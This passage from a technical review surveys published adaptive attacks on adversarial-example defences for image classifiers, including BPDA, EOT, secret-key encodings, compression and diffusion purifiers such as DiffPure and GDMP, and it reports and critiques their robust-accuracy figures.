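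A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. The last row overstates how much better the new attack was, because the attackers in the earlier test did not know the transformation.

Each digit of a thermometer code jumps when brightness passes a threshold. The stand-in replaces the jump with a ramp that rises steadily above the threshold. This cut accuracy to 1% at half the budget in the table. With adversarial training, the encoded network kept 30% accuracy, but adversarial training alone keeps almost 50%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against Buckman and colleagues' weaker attack.

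Xie and colleagues had attacked their own random resizing with a small set of fixed patterns, and considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. EOT avoids this problem by sampling patterns instead of trying them all. The resulting images fooled the classifier in all ten runs.

Of the transformations Guo and colleagues tested, cropping was defeated with EOT alone, and rounding and JPEG with BPDA, using the identity function as the stand-in. Quilting and total variation minimisation are random and also lack a useful gradient, so the attack on them combined EOT and BPDA. Quilting may work better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender builds the quilt.

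An evaluator should suspect that the gradient is misleading if an attacker with full access does worse than one who borrows adversarial examples from another network, if many small steps work no better than one large step, or if an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation ever fails. Thermometer encoding had already shown the first of these signs in its designers' own results.

### Poor stand-ins and poor averages

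BPDA can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) attacked two JPEG settings on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD with BPDA left accuracies of 17% and 27%, and a gradient-free search lowered these to 5% and 6%. When an image counted as correct only if it withstood every attack, accuracies were 0.6% and 2.3%. Accuracy fell to 0% for classifiers behind a PCA step, which attackers can differentiate without a stand-in.

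A larger discrepancy appeared in tests of BaRT, a 2019 defence by Raff and colleagues that applies randomly selected image transformations in random order. Its designers trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used those networks for BPDA. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT and compared three sources of gradients. They used images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

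| Gradient used in the attack | Full BaRT | Only transformations with a usable gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Do-nothing stand-in | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks using the trained stand-ins did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. This is partly because each output pixel of these networks depends only on input within about 11 pixels of it, so they cannot reproduce a crop that moves content across a 224-pixel image. Errors also build up when several stand-ins run in sequence.

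Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this type, choosing from 33 transformations and tuning them automatically. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 89% on clean pictures, 71% under a standard EOT attack and 85% under AutoAttack combined with EOT. An attack with a different loss function and optimiser, chosen to cope better with noisy gradients, reduced accuracy to 6%. On CIFAR-10, the new attack was only slightly stronger than the standard one, reducing accuracy to 30% rather than 34%, while AutoAttack left it at 61%. A good attack on a random defence therefore needs more than averaging over draws, and AutoAttack, the standard test suite, is a bad guide to robustness here.

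### Most random defences are not very random

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tests whether attackers had needed EOT. The researchers repeated published attacks with one random draw per step, using smaller steps in most cases and often more steps. Without averaging, the attack on random resizing still succeeded on 100% of pictures, with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. The attack on Guo and colleagues' defence succeeded on 99%, with 1,000 computations instead of 30,000. Even rotating each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction didn't stop a 50-step PGD attack.

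A long attack with small steps averages over the random draws by itself. If the gradient for a pixel is +3 half the time and −1 the other half, an attacker whose steps are proportional to the gradient will move the pixel in the right direction over many steps. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, but its steps have a similar effect when added up over thousands of pixels. Averaging several draws within each step starts to matter when there is much more randomness. When Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of them, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

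A defender could respond by adding more randomness, but this lowers accuracy on clean images. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on transformed images until the transformation no longer affects its predictions. This same retraining helped greatly against attackers unaware of the defence, but Gao and colleagues argue that it also removes the protection, because if the classifier gives the same answer for every random draw, the attacker can ignore the defence too.

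Their theoretical example uses a single number $x$ as the input. Its label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1. The best classifier predicts $y$ from the sign of $x$. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ to $x$, which shifts the data and spreads them out. Retraining corrects for the shift by moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many random draws cancels the effect of the added spread. With $\sigma = 1$ and an attacker who can move $x$ by 0.5, their formulas give the following figures.

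| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, threshold unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, threshold retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the ratio in the last column, which counts only inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack. On that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy. They prove that this trade-off is strict in their setting. In this example, the noise never improves the usual measure, robust accuracy (third column). It improves the ratio by making the classifier get some inputs wrong even without an attack, which excludes them from the count.

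The same pattern appeared on Imagenette. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to a network's inputs, before and after retraining the network. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. At high levels of Gaussian noise, targeted attacks almost never worked on the original network. They worked much more often after retraining, though the noise still gave some protection. These experiments don't rule out every random defence. Gao and colleagues suggest, for instance, splitting a task into independent parts, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them with the same budget.

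### An attacker who can try again

Randomness can even help the attacker. Suppose that the classifier misreads a certain attacked picture on 10% of draws. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^N,$$

which is 65% for ten attempts and over 99% for fifty. An attacker who needs to get past a filter only once can simply submit the same picture again. If the defender uses the same random draw every time, repeating the picture achieves nothing.

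In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) prove that any random classifier is as accurate on average at the first attempt as the same classifier fixed to one random draw, but only the random one can get worse when an attacker repeats the attempt. How much worse depends on how its errors are spread across pictures. If it always misreads one picture in ten and never misreads the others, its average error is 10%, but the attacker gains nothing by retrying.

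Voting over many noisy copies reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A vote over 100 copies almost never fails on a picture that the classifier misclassifies 10% of the time. If it misclassifies the picture 45% of the time, always with the same wrong label, the vote fails in about 13% of attempts, and the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 76%. Lucas and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which takes such a vote over copies with Gaussian noise, on CIFAR-10. With 100 copies per vote, its accuracy still fell as the number of attempts rose, while the accuracy of the version with fixed noise did not.

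Their argument holds only if attempts take little effort and failures have no consequences. A service that blocks an account after three suspicious uploads doesn't meet the second condition. Fixed noise also stops only exact repetition, since an attacker can change the picture slightly for each attempt.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether fixing the noise makes a defence weaker against an attacker with full access. For randomised smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more noisy copies. A defence that refines noisy pictures with an energy-based model (a network that scores how plausible a picture is) also performed almost identically in both versions. They concluded that these defences are robust because of averaging or refinement, and that randomness is unnecessary.

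DiffPure fits this conclusion less well. With fresh noise each time, it kept 88% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, but with one fixed noise pattern it kept only 67%. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the original 88%. Cycling through three patterns isn't fully deterministic, because the answer can depend on when the picture arrives, so a persistent attacker gets up to three different chances.

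Fixed noise makes a defence easier to check. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around a picture point by point and compared the results with PGD. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable picture that any method found. On a network with a defence known to obstruct gradients, one run of PGD found 63% of such pictures and the point-by-point search found 95%. When a crude search beats PGD like this, the adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient doesn't lead PGD to them.

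### Making the attack more expensive

One argument for randomness is that it makes an attacker work harder. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured this extra effort in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. Their own defence adds a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then rounds the result. They attacked this defence, along with a cropping defence and another noise-based defence, on 100 ImageNet pictures. They used BPDA, EOT or both to try to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label.

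All the defences failed, but more noise delayed the failure. Against defences without randomness, the attacker needed fewer than 20 iterations to give the chosen label a probability of 0.8. With the noise-and-rounding defence, reaching 0.6 took about 45 iterations at $\delta = 0.1$ and 140 at $\delta = 0.2$. Confident misclassification also required a larger perturbation, with a relative size above 0.025 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.035 at $\delta = 0.2$, compared with less than 0.02 for defences without randomness.

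Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough if the attacker has to work in real time or can make only small changes. The time limit seems hard to rely on. Athalye and colleagues ordinarily ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, and they argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The limit on the size of changes is more promising, since robustness means that an attack needs a larger perturbation. But the figures come from one attack, and a better one might need smaller changes. With rounding to 5 bits, adding noise with $\delta = 0.1$ also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 69.4% to 63%.

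### Secret keys

A second reply is to give the defender information that the attacker lacks. The defender chooses a secret key once, uses it to scramble every picture, and trains the classifier on the scrambled pictures. EOT is less suited to a fixed secret key than to fresh randomness. An attacker can sample keys, but the classifier works properly with only one of them, so an average over guessed keys mostly covers combinations of key and classifier that the defender never uses.

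In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) rearranged all of a picture's pixels using a secret key. On MNIST, attacks computed without the key caused an ordinary classifier to misclassify 92 to 100% of digits, compared with 9 to 18% for the keyed classifier. Rearranging pixels loses no information and doesn't shrink the perturbation, so the protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret. They exclude attackers with full access. They also assume that nobody can observe the scrambled picture inside the system, because anyone who could would easily work out the key or train a replacement for the scrambling step.

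Scrambling a whole photograph makes it very hard to classify. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, instead scrambled the values within small blocks, using the same scrambling for every block and leaving the blocks in place. They also tried inverting or encrypting half of the values in each block. They gave the attacker the algorithm and the classifier's weights but not the key. With encryption in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.3% without an attack and 91.5% under PGD at 8/255. The attacks included EOT over 30 guessed keys.

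A block of 4 by 4 colour pixels has 48 values, which can be rearranged in about $10^{61}$ ways, so guessing is hopeless. Rusu and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to guess. They kept the published classifier $f$ frozen and trained a new network $h_\psi$, with adjustable weights $\psi$, to put in front of it in place of the secret step:

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(h_\psi(x)),\, y)\big].$$

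The attacker trains a network $h_{\psi^*}$ to replace the defence's transformation, turning ordinary pictures into inputs that $f$ labels correctly. The attacker then runs PGD on $f(h_{\psi^*}(x))$, where every step has a gradient, and submits the result to the real system. Against block shuffling, this lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 0%. Without the trained replacement, the best attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 left accuracy at 69%. Block shuffling is a simple operation, which may be why a replacement for it works so well.

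Rusu and colleagues also designed a keyed encoding that is harder to replace. For each picture, the defence trains a tiny network to predict each pixel's colour from its position, starting from the same secret initial weights. It stops training early and passes the activity of a middle layer to the classifier instead of the predicted colours. With the correct key, the classifier was right on 93% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Across 100,000 wrong keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and was at most 57%.

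The replacement attack reduced this defence's accuracy to 35% at 8/255, and to 61% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Both figures are far better than those for block shuffling, but Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust, and the 35% is an upper limit because an attack they did not try could lower it. Encoding one small image also takes about as much computation as running a very large classifier on it.

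*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence, and proposes using several secret keys together. Any keyed defence depends on the key staying secret. To rule out the replacement attack, the defender must also withhold the classifier's weights or make the secret step too complicated to replace. Changing the key after a leak means retraining the classifier.

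### When the attack comes after compression

JPEG removes some perturbations when the system compresses a picture after the attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on pictures that are already compressed. The attacker then needs no gradient through the compression, because the classifier receives $C(x) + \eta$ instead of $C(x + \delta)$. Here $C$ is the compression, $x$ is the original picture, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are perturbations added before and after compression.

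They propose that compression discards evidence for the right label, which leaves the picture closer to a decision boundary. To test this, they took 100 correctly classified pictures, built a grid of small changes to each along the gradient direction and a random direction, and compressed every point on the grid. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the share of points classified correctly shrank, and so did the classifier's average margin.

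On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-18 network was 45.9% accurate when the FGSM attack came before compression and 8.5% accurate when it came after. Whether compression helps the attacker depends on how that 8.5% compares with accuracy under FGSM without compression, for which Evans and colleagues give two values, 23.4% and 10.0%. Compression could therefore lower accuracy by about 15 points or by less than 2. Their comparison at matched budgets suggests the effect is small.

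| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget, but in these figures it shrinks. In another of their CIFAR-100 comparisons, PGD was stronger without compression, leaving 0.01% accuracy compared with 4.7% with JPEG first.

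The differences on ImageNet are larger. With ResNet-50, FGSM left 52.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 32.6% on compressed ones, and PGD left 9.7% and 1.0%. However, the listed default attack settings allow at least twice the budget after compression, although the text describes the budgets as identical. JPEG alone, at a stronger compression setting, also lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%. The most convincing evidence comes from six adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100, for which Evans and colleagues state a single budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when the pictures were compressed first.

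They also offer a mathematical argument, but it uses an inequality in the wrong direction. A limit on how fast the classifier's output can change guarantees that an attacker must move the picture at least a certain distance, but they use it to conclude that a certain distance is enough. The case for their mechanism therefore rests on the experiments.

The attack is possible where a service accepts compressed files and passes them to its classifier without compressing them again. It doesn't apply directly to JPEG as a defence, which compresses the picture after the attacker has changed it. The budget is also measured from the compressed picture, so the total difference from the original can exceed it. The grid test is more relevant to a defender because it compressed the pictures after changing them. It suggests that heavy compression reduces the margin for error even in that order, at least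 for networks like these, which Evans and colleagues had not retrained on compressed pictures.

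## Tests of reconstruction against attackers who know the defence

A reconstruction defence replaces the submitted picture with a new one before classification. Because the defence computes the new picture from the submitted one, an attacker who knows the computation can choose a change to the submitted picture for its effect on the new one. The attacker therefore keeps some control over what the classifier receives, which designers had hoped to prevent.

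### Steering a reconstruction

Let $u = g(x)$ be the reconstructed picture. The attacker needs the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L,$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ describes how each pixel of the reconstruction responds to each pixel of the input. This is the chain rule that also works against non-invertible encoders, with a denoiser in place of the encoder. PGD can use it to search for inputs whose reconstructions the classifier gets wrong, whether or not any of the original perturbation remains in them.

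Even a perfect reconstructor lets some changes through. In the earlier two-pixel example, it let through changes that kept the second pixel twice as bright as the first. Gradients passed back through the reconstructor always point towards such changes, so an attacker who knows the defence can use the gradients to find them instead of relying on luck.

A reconstructor can also enlarge a change to its input. In the earlier one-pixel DiffPure example, the denoiser returns −1 or +1, whichever is nearer. An input of −0.01 becomes −1 and 0.01 becomes +1, so a change of 0.02 grows to 2. Few clean pictures lie that close to a point where the output switches, but DiffPure's added noise brings them closer by obscuring some of the detail that indicates their class.

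Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, measured this kind of enlargement on CIFAR-10. They compared attacked pictures with the originals before and after denoising, using the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute changes. Denoising multiplied the average distance by about two and a half, from 7.51 to 18.68.

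### A denoiser in front of a robust classifier

Enlarged changes are a particular problem for adversarially trained classifiers, which learn to withstand changes up to a fixed size. Zhou and colleagues put several denoisers in front of a ResNet-18 trained this way and attacked the whole system with PGD at 8/255.

| Denoiser | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% |
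| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.5% | 43.9% |

With HGD, the system loses more than four fifths of its robust accuracy, and this loss does not show in its clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained APE-G and HGD on adversarial examples made for a classifier alone, so neither denoiser was trained on attacks that targeted it. Their own method, JATP, trains on attacks against the whole system. This recovers most of the lost robust accuracy, but the best result is only 0.6 points higher than with no denoiser.

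ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps, has the same problem. Its designers attacked it using BPDA, treating the whole defence as the identity function when computing gradients, and reported 35% accuracy for an ordinary classifier and 50% for an adversarially trained one. They repeated the attack from several random starting points, but computed each gradient with only one random mask. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 40 masks at every step, which lowered accuracy to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net keeps over 40% on the same type of network. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the combined system did worse because its designers had trained it against their own weaker attack.

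They also looked into where the remaining 15% came from. In the version they studied most closely, the output of the gap-filling step was roughly the same as the picture with pixels missing. When they attacked the classifier without ME-Net in front of it, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness may therefore come from training on damaged pictures rather than from the reconstruction.

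### Getting a gradient through a diffusion model

Diffusion purifiers were harder to attack because an ordinary backward pass through all their denoising steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Designers of other diffusion purifiers mostly relied on BPDA.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened diffusion chain, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that it fits in memory. They then tested the resulting pictures on the real defence. Their PGD attack ran for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step, on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255.

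DiffPure's accuracy was 81.5% under BPDA and 74.4% with adjoint gradients, but 46.8% with the new gradients. GDMP, which pulls the image towards the input during denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with the new gradients. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0% when the attack used DISCO's real gradient. Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.8% under PGD, and they recommend PGD with EOT for testing such defences.

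Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, solved the memory problem without shortening the chain. They stored only the picture at each step and recomputed the network's internal values one step at a time on the way back, so that memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. They also gave the attack a second aim. Let $x_t$ be the picture at noise level $t$ while DiffPure adds noise, and $x'_t$ the picture at the same level while it removes noise. The attacker maximises

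$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha(t)$ are weights. The second term rewards changes that push the reconstruction off course at intermediate steps, where the gradient has less far to travel.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy with DiffPure fell to 46.9%, from 70.6% under Nie and colleagues' attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, with the WideResNet-50-2 classifier, it fell from 44.4% to 31.3%. Two attacks that use no gradients left accuracy with DiffPure at about 83% on CIFAR-10, so they are a poor way to check whether its gradients are misleading.

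Lee and Kim had reached almost the same CIFAR-10 figure without the second aim, which suggests that better gradients account for most of the attack's effect. Later tests support this. With accurate gradients, adding the second aim made no difference to DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote, and it weakened the attack on ImageNet.

### Ten purifications instead of one

Another weakness of all these tests was that evaluators usually purified the finished picture only once, although DiffPure is random. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified each picture ten times and counted it as robust only if the classifier was right every time. The table gives this score for three purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with the average share of purifications that led to the right label. LM, one of the three, adjusts the picture to lower the diffusion model's prediction error.

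| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, any of ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, any of ten | LM, average | LM, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| PGD | 52.7% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 36.9% | 18.0% | 9.4% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% | 41.6% | 27.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% |

Changing the scoring alone lowers DiffPure's DiffHammer result by 20 points. Part of that drop is unrelated to attacks, since 23% of clean images are misclassified at least once in ten purifications. The any-of-ten score of 22.7% should therefore be compared with the 76.6% clean accuracy under the same scoring, not with the usual clean accuracy of 91%.

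For an attacker who has a single attempt, the average is the better guide.

DiffHammer also changes how the attack handles randomness. If half of the purifications produce a gradient of +3 for some pixel and the other half −3, EOT averages these to zero and makes no progress. DiffHammer looks for the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can fool, and gives their gradients more weight. In this example, it would pick one half and ignore the other. A perturbation that fools half of all purifications is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

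Wang, Fu and colleagues then put the purifiers in front of two adversarially trained classifiers, whose accuracy under attack was 60.0% and 53.1% without a purifier. Under the most effective of four attacks in each case, five of the six combinations of purifier and classifier had lower average accuracy than the classifier alone, and the sixth matched it. The any-of-ten scores were between 32% and 46%. The purifiers thus added randomness without making these classifiers more robust, much as Zhou and colleagues had found with simpler denoisers.

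### Corrected gradients and majority votes

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in the code for earlier attacks, including attacks meant to use exact gradients. In some, a rounding difference probably made the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Others averaged too few random draws. Attacks on guided purifiers such as GDMP ignored one route by which the input affects the output, because the guidance is itself a gradient and standard software does not differentiate it again by default. DiffHammer's code also implemented Lee and Kim's shortcut incorrectly.

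Kassis and colleagues wrote a replacement, DiffGrad, that recomputes each step with the same noise and noise levels. To isolate the effect of the gradients, they first kept the old scoring, with one purification per picture. DiffPure's accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 62.1% in an earlier full-gradient test, and GDMP's was 19.5%, compared with 24.5%. The DiffPure figure is close to those reported by Lee and Kim and by Kang and colleagues.

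They then purified each picture ten times and scored it in two ways. The first was any-of-ten scoring. The second treats majority voting as a defence, in which the system classifies $K$ purified copies and returns the most common label:

$$\text{MV}_K(x) = \operatorname{mode}\big\{f(g_1(x)), \dots, f(g_K(x))\big\}.$$

As with randomised smoothing, a vote protects well against perturbations that work only occasionally. To beat the vote reliably, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on well over half of the purifications.

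The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. Every attack except BPDA uses DiffGrad.

| Attack | DiffPure, any of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, any of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |
| AutoAttack | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |

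Kassis and colleagues use the AutoAttack row as their main result and attribute the small differences in the any-of-ten columns to chance, but DiffHammer's 10.2% is a tighter upper limit for DiffPure than 17.2%. Against GDMP with a vote, DiffHammer does clearly worse than AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues argue that DiffHammer is wrong to divide purifications into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, because an attack with correct gradients can change how all of them behave. DiffHammer may also do worse because it concentrates on one group, which is enough to succeed once in ten attempts but may not be enough to win a vote.

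The ImageNet tests at 4/255 used eight purifications per picture. With WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure had an accuracy of 12.1% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure and 29.7% under majority vote, compared with 77.0% on clean pictures. With DeiT-S, a transformer, the figures were 21.1% and 32.8%.

Each test used only 256 pictures because purification is slow. With that sample size, chance alone could move a score of 39.5% by about six points in either direction, which is too little to affect the main finding. For comparison, Wesego and Rooshenas list an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 with 66.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 87.5% accuracy on clean pictures. The best adversarially trained model today should do at least as well. These classifiers also give the same answer every time they see the same picture, so an attacker gains nothing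 by resubmitting it.

### Smooth perturbations

DiffPure was still somewhat robust with majority voting, so Kassis and colleagues designed another attack for it by adapting UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image and passes the result through a series of filters $F_\theta$ that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker tunes along with $\delta$. The filters make the perturbation smooth by spreading each change over neighbouring pixels.

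A perceptual distance takes the place of the norm budget. LPIPS compares two pictures by how an image-recognition network responds to them, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The attacker minimises

$$\ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x, F_\theta(x+\delta)\big) - 0.05,\ 0\big\},$$

where $\ell$ becomes smaller as the defended classifier becomes more wrong, and $c$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

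A simple linear denoiser shows why smooth changes might survive. If a pattern has variance $S$ across clean pictures and the defence adds noise with variance $N$, the best linear estimate keeps a share $S/(S+N)$ of the pattern's amplitude in the noisy picture, including any part the attacker added. Broad changes in brightness are common in photographs, so $S$ might be nine times $N$, and the denoiser would keep 90% of the attacker's change. It would keep only 10% of a change to a fine checkerboard pattern, for which $S$ might be a ninth of $N$. Diffusion models are not linear, but they also learn that photographs contain more broad variation than fine checkerboards. Smooth changes can also be larger than pixel-by-pixel changes before people notice them.

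The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.7% or 3.1%, depending on the classifier, even with voting over 128 purifications. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.4%. On ImageNet, with eight votes, neither purifier exceeded 0.4% with any of three classifiers. Using an adversarially trained classifier with DiffPure did not help, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.8%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 39.5% under AutoAttack, because the smooth attack may change pixels by more than 8/255. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier work that found it imperceptible, and did not test it on human observers themselves. The result shows that a defence can do moderately well under a norm budget and still fail against changes that a person may not notice.

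### What the theorem says

Kassis and colleagues also present a theorem about why diffusion purification fails. According to the theorem, an attacker who follows exact gradients through the purifier changes which pictures the diffusion model produces, shifting them towards ones that the classifier gets wrong. Supporters of the method had reasoned that the diffusion model returns only natural pictures and so cannot output an adversarial example. The proof writes the chance of misclassification as an average over all possible denoising paths and differentiates that average.

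The attacker changes the input, which in turn changes every intermediate picture. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, although the notation suggests that the attacker rewrites them. The theorem describes what the attack optimises, but it doesn't show that a successful perturbation exists within a given budget or that gradient steps will find one. For example, a purifier that restored every attacked picture perfectly would fit the same description, but its gradient would be zero and the attack would fail. The evidence that DiffPure and GDMP are vulnerable comes from the experiments.

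### One attack on eight purifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret gives a defender some protection, using ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but not the purifier in front of it. The attacker ran PGD through a substitute purifier, a diffusion model with only three denoising steps, and submitted the resulting pictures to eight other systems. For comparison, the attacker also used blurring with a little added noise as the substitute. The table gives the share of pictures that each system misclassified.

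| Purifier in the target system | No attack | Unaware PGD | Attack through diffusion substitute | Attack through blur substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Blur with noise | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 7.8% |
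| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 10.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 16.2% |

The attack through the diffusion substitute succeeded on 79.5% of pictures on average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give an average of 80.4%, which includes an undefended classifier. Perturbations that survive a diffusion purifier also tend to survive simpler processing such as JPEG, but those made to survive blurring mostly fail against diffusion. The choice of substitute therefore matters more to the attacker than knowing the exact purifier. Switching between these purifiers at random would not help the defender much, since one perturbed picture can fool most of them.

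The attacker had the exact classifier, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole system is private. Adversarial examples transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples on one of four such classifiers and tried them on the others, only 5.8% succeeded on average.

The study also suggests why BPDA works badly on diffusion purifiers. Using the identity function as a stand-in for the defence suits blurring and JPEG, but diffusion purifiers make much larger, structured changes even to clean pictures.

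Wang, Zheng and colleagues included a version of DiffBreak's perceptual attack, using the same substitute. They set its LPIPS limit to 0.0258 to match the distance of their own perturbations. The attack fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of pictures, compared with 63.6% for plain PGD. Part of the perceptual attack's strength in Kassis and colleagues' tests may therefore come from their looser limit of 0.05, although an attack through a substitute does not fully repeat those tests.

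### Purifiers published since DiffBreak

MimicDiffusion generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the submitted picture only to guide the process. MimicDiffusion reported over 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks. According to Kassis and colleagues, those attacks had no meaningful gradient, because the attacker's picture affects the output only through the guidance. When they restored the missing gradients, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26 to 28% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to below 5% when one misclassified purification counted as a successful attack.

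The purifiers from 2026 have had only some of these tests. Dou and colleagues tested AMRM-Pure using AutoAttack with full gradients through the diffusion process, and Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD with EOT attacks. Both approaches address the problem of poor gradients. But both teams report ordinary robust accuracy, which is not equivalent to any-of-ten or majority-vote scores, so their results are not comparable with DiffBreak's figures for DiffPure.

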